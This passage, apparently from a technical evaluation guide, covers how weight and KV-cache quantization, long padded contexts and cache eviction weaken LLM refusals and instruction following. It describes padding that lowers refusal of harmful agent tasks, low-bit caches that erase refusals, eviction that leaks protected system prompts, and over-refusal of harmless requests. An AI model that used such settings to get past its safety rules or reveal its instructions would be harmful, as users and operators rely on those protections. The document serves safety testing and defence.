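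Anand and Chattaraj combined rules at random, and their three models followed 96% of rules when given one and between 20% and 60% when given twenty. Some of that decline was unavoidable because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of rules were logically impossible to follow together. A random set of 16 of their 22 rules contains about eight such pairs on average. The rule to write JSON was incompatible with nine others, so obeying it could mean breaking all nine. A quantized build that resolved such conflicts differently would get a different score even if its ability had not changed.

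Three rules can conflict even when no two of them do, so checking pairs isn't enough. Vasileva gives the example of a 50-word reply with six sentences of at least ten words each. Her program rejected about 98% of random combinations of twelve rules. For 16 rules, it is easier to start with types that combine well, such as required words, forbidden words, a fixed opening and a range of lengths. Eliav reached 160 rules this way. The tester can confirm that a set is possible by finding one reply that passes every check.

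The order of the rules should vary between requests but be the same for both builds. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect with up to twelve rules, but Kutomanov describes earlier work in which some models favoured rules near the start of a list and others favoured rules near the end. More rules also make a prompt longer, and length alone can reduce the performance of 4-bit builds, so the tester can pad the shorter prompts with background on the topic that contains no instructions and none of the words mentioned in the rules. All replies should have the same target length and a generous output limit.

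Testing new requests is usually more informative than repeating the same one. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, perfect replies increased only about two-fifths as much as they would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to repeat their failures.

**Calculating the interaction.** Suppose the baseline's per-rule score falls from 95% with one rule to 80% with 16, and the quantized build's falls from 94% to 72%. The interaction is

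(72 − 80) − (94 − 95) = −7 points.

The quantized build lost 22 points as the prompt gained more rules, while the baseline lost 15. Refusals need a separate count because a single refusal breaks many rules at once. In Vasileva's test, refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on prompts that were possible to satisfy, so a build that became more cautious could look worse at following instructions.

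Vasileva warns that an attacker might use a long list of rules to make a model neglect its safety rules, but she tested only ordinary rules. To test this in a quantized build, the tester can include one safety rule at every level, with an ordinary rule of the same form for comparison. For example, if the model is asked to summarize a customer's record for a delivery company, the safety rule could forbid repeating the customer's phone number, and the ordinary rule could forbid repeating the order number. A program can then check whether either number appears in the summary.

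The two rules need the same form because form affects which rules a model drops. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory rules. When one rule required a word and another banned a letter in it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. Rules that forbid a string are also among the easiest to follow, so the test should include a second safety rule that the model must apply throughout the reply. This rule could require a fixed warning after every paragraph that mentions a medicine, paired with an ordinary rule that requires a fixed sentence after every paragraph that mentions a price.

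Suppose that with 16 rules, the baseline reveals the phone number in 4% of replies and the order number in 4%. If the quantized build reveals them in 12% and 11%, it has become worse at following prohibitions in general. If it reveals them in 12% and 5%, it has mainly become worse at following the safety rule, and the average over all 16 rules would barely change.

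## Testing under long context

Quantization frees memory, which people often use for longer inputs. Mekala and colleagues point out that a 4-bit model could in theory handle much more text on the same hardware. A request may therefore reach the model along with a manual, a long conversation or several pages of search results. A quantized model that refuses a harmful request sent alone may not refuse the same request within a long context.

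Context load has four parts, and a tester should vary them separately.

| Part | Possible values | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No padding up to the longest input users will send | The request becomes a smaller share of what the model reads |
| Kind of text | Random tokens, unrelated prose, related prose, other tasks | Some text competes with the request for the model's attention |
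| Position | Before or after the request | The model may have to act on something it read 100,000 tokens earlier |
| Source | User's message, system prompt, chat history, tool output | Models learn to treat these differently |

Lengthening an input can make unsafe content harder to detect both by adding text and by diluting the unsafe passage. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tests these effects separately in safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. One set of inputs surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text, and the other repeated the passage to fill the same space. As inputs grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition. Most of the loss therefore came from diluting the unsafe passage. The relative size of the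 two effects might be different in chat models, but the same two conditions would measure it.

### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks described earlier. They used the easiest version of its 44 public test tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that any failure would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty. They measured how often each agent refused and how much of each task it completed. The table shows the results as they added random tokens after the task.

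| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200K tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200K tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Changed little until close to the model's limit, then jumped | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10K tokens, the longest padding tried |

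The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives about 10%, while the body describes the rate as half the original 80%, which would be 40%.

Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast became less able to do the tasks at all as padding increased, so refusal rates alone are a misleading measure of safety here. Judged only by refusals, GPT-4.1-nano would appear safer with padding and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50K and 100K tokens, however, so fewer refusals did not lead to more completed harm. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate was lower at 800K tokens than at 200K, while its performance continued to decline.

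The kind and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed most of the steps in harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, fewer with related Wikipedia articles, fewer still with random tokens, and fewest with other tasks it was told to ignore. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which leaves the instructions close to the point where the agent begins to act.

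With longer contexts, a larger proportion of Grok 4 Fast's refusals also came after it had made at least one tool call, so an agent might refuse just as often but do more before it stops.

These results show that padding can greatly raise or lower refusal rates, but the estimates are rough because the test had only 44 tasks. A rise from 5% to 40% is a change of about 16 tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also reached the models through outside services, which may add their own safety filters, and they did not compare builds of different precision.

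### Confusion or caution

A refusal after 200K tokens of padding may mean that the model recognised the harm, but it may also mean that the model lost track of the task or gave a stock reply because the input resembles nothing in its training. A judge that reads only the reply will usually label all of these as refusals, which would favour the worse build in a comparison. For example, if quantization makes a model lose track of the task at 60K tokens instead of 100K, its refusal rate on harmful requests could rise.

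Newer models also decline to answer more often as the context grows, even when the questions are harmless. Eliav filled contexts with facts about an invented universe, then asked questions about them with false premises, such as giving the wrong width for a star and asking whether it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 0% of these questions at 2K tokens, 70% at 64K and 90% at 128K. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% at 2K and 79% at 512K.

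Poor retrieval can't explain all of this, because at 64K tokens every model in the study still answered at least 98% of straightforward questions about the same universe correctly. Claude Haiku could evidently find facts in the text, but it declined most questions that contained an error.

Quantization can also increase such non-answers. When Mekala and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for short biographies, 29% of the 16-bit model's replies contained no checkable claim, compared with 52% of the NF4 version's. Those prompts were short and harmless.

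Two extra runs help show whether a model failed to carry out a harmful request out of caution or because the long context confused it. The first puts a harmless version of the request, as in the agent tests, inside the same padding. The second keeps the original request and padding but asks the model to restate the request without carrying it out. A model may decline to repeat a harmful request, so it is more reliable to ask for a neutral detail, such as the first tool the request mentions or an order number in it.

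| Harmful request | Harmless twin | Restates the detail | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Completes | Yes | Caution about the harm |
| Refuses | Refuses | Yes | General reluctance in long contexts |
| Refuses | Refuses or fails | No | The model has lost the request |
| Complies | Completes | Yes | Refusal has failed |

The second row shows why restating isn't enough by itself, since Claude Haiku would probably have passed that check at 64K. The harmless twin also has to match the harmful task closely. According to *AgentBoundary* (2026), AgentHarm's own harmless tasks measure whether an agent is useful, but they do not hold the tools, starting state and available actions fixed while changing only the fact that makes an action permissible. The harmless scores of Hadeliya and colleagues therefore show a general loss of ability but cannot explain individual refusals.

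Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 more recent models at up to 64K tokens. They mainly studied harmful requests split into fragments, but one of their control conditions is more useful here. In that condition, they inserted each of 100 harmful requests, word for word, at a random point in a book's text, then asked the model to describe the complete procedure. A reply counted as safe unless the judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request.

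| | No padding | 16K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Safe replies, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Safe replies, GPT-oss-20b | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmless requests recovered, GPT-oss-20b | 95% | 90% | 75% |

Nine of the models stayed at 98% or above at 64K, so long padding has little effect on whether many recent models refuse blatant requests, though Gemini 3 Flash is an exception. The last row is a reason for some caution about the high scores, because a model that misses a harmful request also produces a "safe" reply. At 64K tokens, GPT-oss-20b failed to recover a quarter of the harmless requests that Fu and colleagues hid in the same way.

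### What quantization does to long inputs

None of these studies compared models at different precisions. Mekala and colleagues did, but they measured retrieval, which is finding a fact hidden in a long passage. They tested Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. Each model ran at 16 bits and in five quantized forms: FP8, 8-bit GPTQ, 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and NF4.

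On RULER, an English test, every method performed much like the original model at 8K tokens. At 64K and 128K, the 8-bit methods lost less than 5 points on average, while the 4-bit losses grew with length, reaching an average of as much as 23 points at 128K. NF4, the default 4-bit option in widely used software, performed worst.

The losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English. On OneRuler, which covers 26 languages, no 4-bit method lost more than 4.6 points in English, averaged over the two longer lengths. NF4 lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with little online text. The 8-bit methods stayed within about 2 points of the original in every group.

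Individual builds varied widely around these averages. Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on OneRuler with NF4, the largest loss in the study, but Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6 points with the same method. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30.7 points on RULER with NF4, yet its NF4 build scored highest of its quantized builds on OneRuler. A build's score on one retrieval test is therefore a poor predictor of its score on a similar one.

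Quantization does not always do more damage as the context grows. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) tests Qwen3.8-27B with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. In 48 of its 64 layers, this model keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it. The 4-bit build's loss was 0.081 nats per token higher than the original's in the first half of a 32K-token input, but only 0.011 higher in the second half. In simulations that rounded single layers, the error in the summary was about 13% after 256 tokens and 12% after 32,768. New text keeps overwriting old entries, including their errors, so the error did not build up. All the paper's builds also scored 100% on RULER at 32K and 64K, but perfect scores cannot show differences between builds.

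The effect of a retrieval loss on refusal is hard to predict. A quantized model that misses a harmful request in a document will neither refuse nor fulfil it, but one that misses a safety rule in a long system prompt may break that rule.

No published study appears to test how weight precision and context length together affect refusal. The closest is a small test in which Xu and colleagues rounded only the KV cache and found no systematic worsening with up to 8,192 tokens of filler. Fu and colleagues tested three natively 4-bit models (two sizes of GPT-oss, and Kimi K2 Thinking), and all three gave safe replies to at least 98% of the blatantly harmful requests at 64K tokens. So models with 4-bit weights can still refuse in long contexts, at least if they were trained that way. But these three have no 16-bit originals to compare against, so the effect of rounding is unknown.

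### Calculating the interaction

To fill this gap for a particular build, a tester needs four refusal rates, from the same harmful requests. These are invented.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 80% |
| Quantized build | 90% | 68% |
| Effect of quantization | −2 points | −12 points |

As with added rules, the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

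(68 − 80) − (90 − 92) = −10 points.

A tester who ran only the quantized build would see refusal fall by 22 points, although padding costs the original 12 points as well.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97% is the same as a fall from 60% to 58%, but the first triples the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a refusal rate p, reflect this difference. In the example, quantization lowers the log-odds by 0.245 in the short context and by 0.633 in the long one, so the interaction is about −0.39.

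The interaction appears in both percentage points and log-odds, but part of the 10-point figure comes from the percentage-point scale alone. If quantization had lowered the log-odds of refusal by the same 0.245 at both context lengths, the quantized build would have refused 75.8% of requests in the long context, a loss of 4.2 points. The tester would then have reported an interaction of −2.2 points, even though the effect on the log-odds was constant.

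The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales. Suppose quantization lowers refusal from 99% to 97% in the short context and from 60% to 55% in the long one. The drop in the long context is larger in percentage points (5 compared with 2) but much smaller in log-odds (0.20 compared with 1.12), so the log-odds interaction is +0.91.

This can happen if padding narrows the refusal token's margin, described earlier, because a rounding error of the same size then flips more decisions in the long context. Percentage points are the better measure for a release decision because they show how many refusals are lost, which is what users experience. Log-odds are better for testing whether long text makes the rounding itself more harmful. The tester should choose the main scale before seeing the results.

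*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) measured this kind of interaction, though only for recall in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. The prompts repeatedly changed a person's mood, occupation or similar attribute, and the model had to give the latest value. Across three models, each doubling of the number of updates lowered the log-odds of a correct answer under NF4 by a further 0.046 relative to 16 bits. When the values were numbers, such as a temperature or a stock price, each doubling raised the log-odds by 0.053 relative to 16 bits. More updates therefore made the effect of quantization worse or better depending on the kind of text, and a test with only one kind of filler would have missed this.

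Their results for Qwen2.5-7B also show how a ceiling effect can hide an interaction between precision and the number of updates. Up to 32 updates, the model scored at least 96% at every precision. At 64 updates, it scored 81.0% at 16 bits and 68.3% with NF4. If the test had stopped at 32, NF4 would have appeared to cause almost no loss. The model's average loss over all prompts, including those with numbers, was only 1.1 points.

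A low starting score also limits how large a loss a test can show. For example, GPT-4.1-nano refuses about 5% of harmful tasks without padding, so its refusal rate can fall by only about 5 points. In Mekala and colleagues' test of reasoning about whole novels, the 16-bit models scored around 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the small losses from quantization on that test mean little.

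Log-odds don't solve this problem, because they are infinite at 100% and, with 100 prompts, change by 0.70 when a single label changes and refusals drop from 99 to 98. As in short tests, the requests should be ones that the original model refuses often but not always, in this case at both context lengths. Detecting an interaction between quantization and context length also takes a much larger sample than detecting a single difference of the same size.

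### Building the padded prompts

Testing every combination of three long lengths, four kinds of text, two positions and four sources would take 96 long conditions for each build, and some are impossible, such as a system prompt that comes after the request. A smaller design starts from one reference condition, for example 64K tokens of unrelated prose before the request in the user's message. The tester then changes one part at a time, trying two other lengths, three other kinds of text, the other position and three other sources. Counting the reference, that makes ten long conditions, plus one short one. This design can miss parts that cause harm only in combination, so the tester should add the combination closest to the planned use. If the model will read tool logs, for instance, the padding should include real logs.

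Each request should have the same padding in both builds, and different requests should have different padding so that one unusual passage doesn't determine the result. The requests should stay the same at every length, which is why Eliav repeated 20 fixed questions at each length. One model's recall on new questions seemed to improve from 90% to 100% between 256K and 512K tokens, but its scores on the fixed questions were near the maximum at both lengths.

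The filler must not change the request's meaning. Chen and colleagues ran every Wikipedia passage through several safety classifiers and discarded any passage that at least one classifier marked as unsafe. Filler related to the task needs more care, because an article about fraud could give an agent hints for a fraud task or make the agent more suspicious. Hadeliya and colleagues chose related articles with both risks in mind.

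Chat history is the kind of padding whose content is most likely to affect the results. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that the effect of earlier exchanges on later refusals depends on whether the assistant answered harmless or harmful requests in them. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. The conversations were adversarial, so length is only one possible cause of the decline.

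Live conversations are also a poor way to compare builds, because each build writes its own replies. After a few turns the two are responding to different histories, and one early concession can influence everything after it. Replaying a fixed transcript to both builds avoids this. Live conversations are still worth running as a separate test, because users will have them.

The judge should see the request and the reply without the padding. Padding would weaken the judge as well as the model. WildGuard, one of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, caught 86% of unsafe inputs at 256 words and almost none at 32,000. Hadeliya and colleagues had their judges disregard the padding. The judge also needs a label for replies that respond to the filler instead of the request, since these are neither refusals nor compliance.

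### Settings that can imitate an effect of length

Some servers silently truncate prompts that exceed the configured context window and return a normal reply. A test meant to run at 128K tokens may then run at only 32K, and if the server drops the early text, the system prompt with its safety rules may be lost. The window can differ between builds, for example when the original runs on a large server and the 4-bit copy on a laptop. Testers can detect truncation by checking the server's token count, as Kaya did, and by asking the model in a separate run to repeat code words placed at the start and end of the prompt.

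Token counts need checking too, because different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. Eliav found that real counts were 1.1 to 1.6 times the estimates, depending on the provider, and skipped any length that would not fit in the context window. Hadeliya and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.1's window as 128K tokens but report a result for it with 200K tokens of padding. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the actual input was shorter than its label.

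**Context-extension settings.** Many models read beyond their original window by rescaling each token's position information, using methods such as YaRN. In *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the window of Llama-2-7B. The 16-bit model stayed stable with YaRN, while quantized versions degraded much more sharply. With two simpler methods, the quantized models' perplexity rose above 100 on long inputs. The 16-bit and quantized builds therefore need the same method and scaling factor, and the tester should check these in the converted file and the launch command.

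Model settings should also stay the same across context lengths where possible. Mekala and colleagues turned on YaRN for the Qwen2.5 models only above 32K tokens, following the developer's advice. Part of those models' growing losses could therefore come from how quantized weights react to YaRN. YaRN can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models lost accuracy without a similar change in settings.

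Testing the original model only on short prompts can overstate the effect of quantization at long context. Evaluators may run the original this way because a 16-bit model with a long context needs a lot of memory. In Kozyrev and Maiboroda's measurements, the original Qwen3.8-27B had a perplexity of 6.95 on 4K-token windows and 10.35 on the same text inside a 32K-token request. The 4-bit build scored 10.84 at 32K, which is 3.89 above the original's short-context score but only 0.49 above its score at the same length.

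An unexpectedly good result deserves the same suspicion. In an early version of that 4-bit build, the serving software applied the wrong scales to some weights. The build's perplexity at 32K was 6.86, far better than the original model's, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 86.7% to 80.8%.

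## Testing when the attention cache is compressed

Operators compress the KV cache mainly to make room for long contexts. Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in all of its 32 layers, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) every token takes up

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes.

A context of 8,000 tokens needs about 1 GB of cache and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 GB, while the weights take 16 GB. All conversations on a server share one copy of the weights, but each has its own cache, so ten conversations of 100,000 tokens need about 131 GB of cache. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits would save about 12 GB, while storing the cache at 4 bits would save about 98 GB. An operator may reasonably compress the cache and leave the weights at 16 bits, and a test suite that records only weight precision would list this compressed version as the original model.

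The two common ways to compress the cache are quantization and eviction. Cache quantization keeps an entry for every token but stores it in fewer bits, which adds a small error to every entry. Eviction deletes the entries of some tokens, so the model can no longer refer to them. Because eviction can remove a whole instruction and leave the next one intact, the two methods need different tests.

### Refusal with a rounded cache

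Xu and colleagues ran the largest test of how cache quantization affects refusal. They rounded the caches of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, kept the weights at 16 bits, and used 1,894 prompts from five sets. The table shows how often seven of the models refused AdvBench's 520 harmful requests.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits, relative to 16 bits |
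|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 20.2% | About 10,700× |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% | 1.35× |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 74.6% | 16.9% | 1.26× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% | 9.1× |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% | 4.8× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% | 1.5× |
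| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.5% | 3.6× |

The 15.2% loss of refusals mentioned earlier, which Mistral-7B showed at almost unchanged perplexity, is a conditional flip rate for a 4-bit cache. The model refused 328 requests with a 16-bit cache and complied with 50 of those with a 4-bit cache. Its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, so it must also have refused 44 requests that it had previously answered. With an 8-bit cache, it lost about nine refusals and gained about ten. The 4-bit cache therefore changed many more decisions than the 8-bit one, but it hardly made the model more compliant overall.

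Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a loss of safety that perplexity would understate. Its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points while its perplexity rose by a quarter. At the same precision, LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose slightly even though its perplexity nearly quintupled, so no single perplexity limit would have accepted LLaMA and rejected Yi.

No single number of bits is safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits, where its perplexity jumped from 6.5 to 1,803, so a routine quality check would have caught the failure. LLaMA and Gemma kept refusing harmful requests down to 3 bits. All eleven models failed at 2 bits, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

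Compression also damaged another ability before refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B. With an 8-bit cache, the model refused as often as before, despite the loss on IFEval described earlier. Its IFEval score then fell to 31% at 7 bits and 17% at 6. Because even an 8-bit cache can impair a model, a tester should check instruction following before using it as a control.

Most of these tests simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also served Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with a real FP8 cache. FP8 has two main formats, both 8 bits wide. E4M3 uses three bits for the fractional part of a number, so between 1 and 2 it can store steps of 0.125. E5M2 uses two bits, so those steps are 0.25, but it covers a wider overall range. Of the model's 99 refusals at 16 bits, it lost 7 (7.1%) with E4M3 and 30 (30.3%) with E5M2. It had lost 0.2% with simulated 8-bit integers. The test covered only 100 prompts and one model, the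 most fragile of the eleven, so these rates are weak evidence about other models, but they do show that "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for a test record.

The quantization method matters as much at 4 bits. KIVI, a published cache quantizer, gives each channel of the keys its own scale. With KIVI, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 85.8% of the AdvBench requests at 4 bits, compared with 10.0% under the simpler method.

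### Refusing the wrong requests

At 2 bits, the models refused more harmless requests and complied with more harmful ones. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, it complied with 54.9% of those it had refused at 16 bits. These figures imply that it refused at most 58% of the harmful prompts, so it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

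Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell the two apart. Some of it may instead reflect garbled output, since Yi's perplexity had risen from 5.3 to 225 and the annotators in their human audit were told to count garbled replies as refusals.

Another of their experiments shows how much this can distort a comparison. When they rounded only the keys of LLaMA-3.1-8B's cache to 3 bits, the model lost 18 refusals. When they rounded the values as well, it appeared to lose only 8, but the extra damage had made it look safer because the judge counted broken text as refusal. On the 16 prompts where the model complied only when the values were not rounded, its replies averaged 1,137 characters. With the values rounded too, its replies to those prompts averaged 76 characters, and its replies were much less coherent.

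### How a shared scale can erase a channel

Each key or value is a list of numbers, and a channel is one position in that list. A channel with a wide range sets the step size for every channel that shares its scale, just as a large weight does for its group. Suppose the quantizer uses the codes from −7 to 7, and a wide channel and a narrow one have the following values at three tokens.

| Channel | Original values | After rounding with a shared scale | After rounding with separate scales |
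|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 7.0, −3.2, 5.4 | 7, −3, 5 | 7, −3, 5 |
| Narrow | 0.35, −0.12, 0.21 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.20 |

The shared step is 7 / 7 = 1, so every value in the narrow channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, that channel has a step of 0.35 / 7 = 0.05 and keeps almost all its information at the same number of bits.

A channel with small values can still affect attention, because the model calculates attention scores by multiplying keys by a query. If the query has a value of 10 in the narrow channel, that channel would add 3.5 to the first token's raw score. After rounding with the shared scale, it adds nothing. If the model uses that channel to recognise a harmful request, it can no longer do so, even though the wide channel is almost unchanged.

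The size of the benefit from separate scales depends on the ranges. For a set of channels that matter for safety, Xu and colleagues derive the share of the squared rounding error that separate scales remove:

1 − (average squared range of those channels) / (squared range of the widest channel).

For the narrow channel above, this is 1 − (0.35 / 7)² = 99.75%. If the safety-relevant channel is the widest, the result is zero, so separate scales do not help.

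Errors in the keys caused most of the loss in refusals. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the keys to 4 bits eliminated 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only the values eliminated 0.6%. The two effects were closer in Mistral-7B, at 11.6% and 8.8%.

### Per-channel reduction and the four-step diagnosis

The formula needs to know which channels matter, and a tester usually doesn't. Xu and colleagues therefore measure the effect on replies instead. Their per-channel reduction, or PCR, compares the two kinds of scale in a single layer:

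PCR = 1 − (conditional flip rate with separate scales) / (conditional flip rate with one shared scale).

In layer 3 of Mistral-7B, a shared scale at 3 bits flipped 34.2% of refusals and separate scales flipped 7.9%, so PCR is 1 − 7.9 / 34.2, or about 77%. The full diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, leave the others at 16 bits, and count lost refusals on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the highest loss is the critical layer.
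2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals when rounded alone. Four or more above 20% suggest that the damage is spread out and that fixing one layer will not be enough.
3. Calculate PCR at the critical layer, by default on 20 prompts.
4. Choose a repair. If PCR is below 30%, keep the critical layers at 16 bits. If it is above 70% and few layers are vulnerable, give each group of 64 channels its own scale. Otherwise, combine the two.

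The right repair can prevent most of the lost refusals, but it differed between Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen's cache at 16 bits cut its lost refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory, while group scales only reduced them to 88.2%. For Gemma at 2 bits, group scales cut lost refusals from about 92% to 2.7%, while keeping the first two layers at 16 bits only reduced them to 79.2%.

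The diagnosis is less reliable at predicting which repair will work. The same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B had a PCR of 54.5% on Xu and colleagues' set of 63 prompts and 74.2% on AdvBench. Under the published thresholds, the AdvBench result would mean using group scales alone, which is the repair that failed. When Xu and colleagues drew many random sets of 20 prompts for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of the PCR estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. For Gemma-2-9B, 96% of such sets contained no lost refusals, which leaves PCR undefined. They recommend using a larger set when the middle 90% of estimates crosses a threshold.

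The evidence for the low-PCR category is also limited, since none of the eleven models scored below 50% in the main results. The thresholds came from models in the study, although the method also led to the better repair for OLMo-2-7B, which was not in the study.

Most of the experiments simulated compression by rounding each value and immediately restoring it to 16 bits, which reproduces the loss of precision but not the behaviour of a particular server. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B with values physically stored in fewer bits. Of 19 harmful requests the model had refused, it still refused 18 with 8-bit integers and none with 4-bit integers. This agrees with the simulation, but the test covered only one model and a very small set of requests.

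A tester can decide whether a build is acceptable by running the refusal tests with the intended cache settings, without calculating PCR. PCR becomes useful for diagnosis if the build fails and the operator wants to repair it. Any repaired build needs the full tests again, because extra protection can make the model lose more refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.6% of its refusals with three layers at 16 bits and 5.8% with four.

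### The filler-text test

If rounding adds an error to every stored token, a longer context might worsen the effect on safety. Xu and colleagues tested this by placing 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopaedia text before 100 AdvBench requests. They used 4-bit caches for two models and ran a new 16-bit baseline at each length.

Losses did not increase steadily with length in either model. But Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals without any filler and between 91% and 100% with it, so there was almost no room for length to increase the loss. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%. It refused only about 63 of the 100 requests at 16 bits, so even the highest figure represents about nine prompts and has a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 24%. With that much uncertainty, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of length.

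The test suggests that a few thousand tokens of neutral text are unlikely to turn a mostly sound 4-bit cache into a disastrous one, at least for Mistral-7B. It does not show what happens at 100,000 tokens, which is twelve times the longest context tested and closer to the lengths for which operators compress the cache. Results at 8,000 tokens can fail to predict results at that length, as Mekala and colleagues' retrieval tests showed for 4-bit weights. The filler test also used blatant requests placed at the end, where they are easiest for the model to detect. A safety rule at the start of a long context might be more vulnerable.

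### Eviction and lost instructions

Eviction methods differ mainly in how they choose what to delete. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. SnapKV keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last part of the prompt. H2O, TOVA and K-Norm use other measures of importance. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested all five on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using IFEval prompts with one or several instructions.

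Compliance fell faster for some instructions than for others. When StreamingLLM had deleted few cache entries, Llama3 almost always followed instructions about which language to use, but in prompts with several instructions, its compliance with the language instructions fell quickly as more entries were deleted. The methods also ranked differently on the two models, so a result for one combination of model and method is weak evidence about another.

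They then wrote system prompts with two parts: a protection against revealing the instructions, and a directive that set the ordinary task. After compressing the system prompt, they either gave the model a normal request or asked it to repeat all previous instructions. When the protection came first, the models still followed the directive well even after heavy eviction, but they began to reveal the prompt. An operator who tested only the ordinary task would have missed this failure.

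The reason is easiest to see in StreamingLLM. Suppose the protection and the directive are 100 tokens each, and the method keeps half of the 200 entries, the first 4 and the last 96.

| Order | Protection kept | Directive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Protection first | 4% | 96% |
| Directive first | 96% | 4% |

In the experiments, putting the directive first made the models follow it much less reliably. The reversal was not perfectly symmetrical and varied by method. TOVA, for example, tended to keep the protection in either order, perhaps because forceful wording attracts attention.

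Leakage was worst at intermediate levels of eviction. The protection still worked when little was deleted, and when nearly everything was deleted, the model no longer had enough of the text to repeat. A tester who tried only the mildest and most extreme settings could miss the worst leakage.

Two changes reduced leakage with little harm to the directive. One exempted the key sentence of the protection from eviction, and the other evicted the same share of each part. Evicting equal shares improved StreamingLLM on Llama3 by 0.22 but H2O by only 0.006. These figures average the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage across medium to high levels of eviction.

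These experiments compressed fixed system prompts in advance, as operators might do for a prompt they reuse, and did not cover eviction during a conversation. A test with longer prompts, of 3,000 to 4,000 words, was uninformative because the models revealed the prompt even without eviction. Keeping a prompt secret is also a different task from refusing a harmful request.

The evidence on harmful requests is mixed. Ni and Lao (*AnchorKV*, 2026) found that eviction alone made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, 2026) found that much of an apparent drop in refusals could come from how replies are scored. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests after 2,048 tokens of filler and kept the first four cache entries plus the most recent 30%. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when scored by a keyword rule, but went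 from 99.0% to 99.5% when scored by the HarmBench classifier. A person labelled 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. The model was still refusing in words the keyword rule did not recognise.

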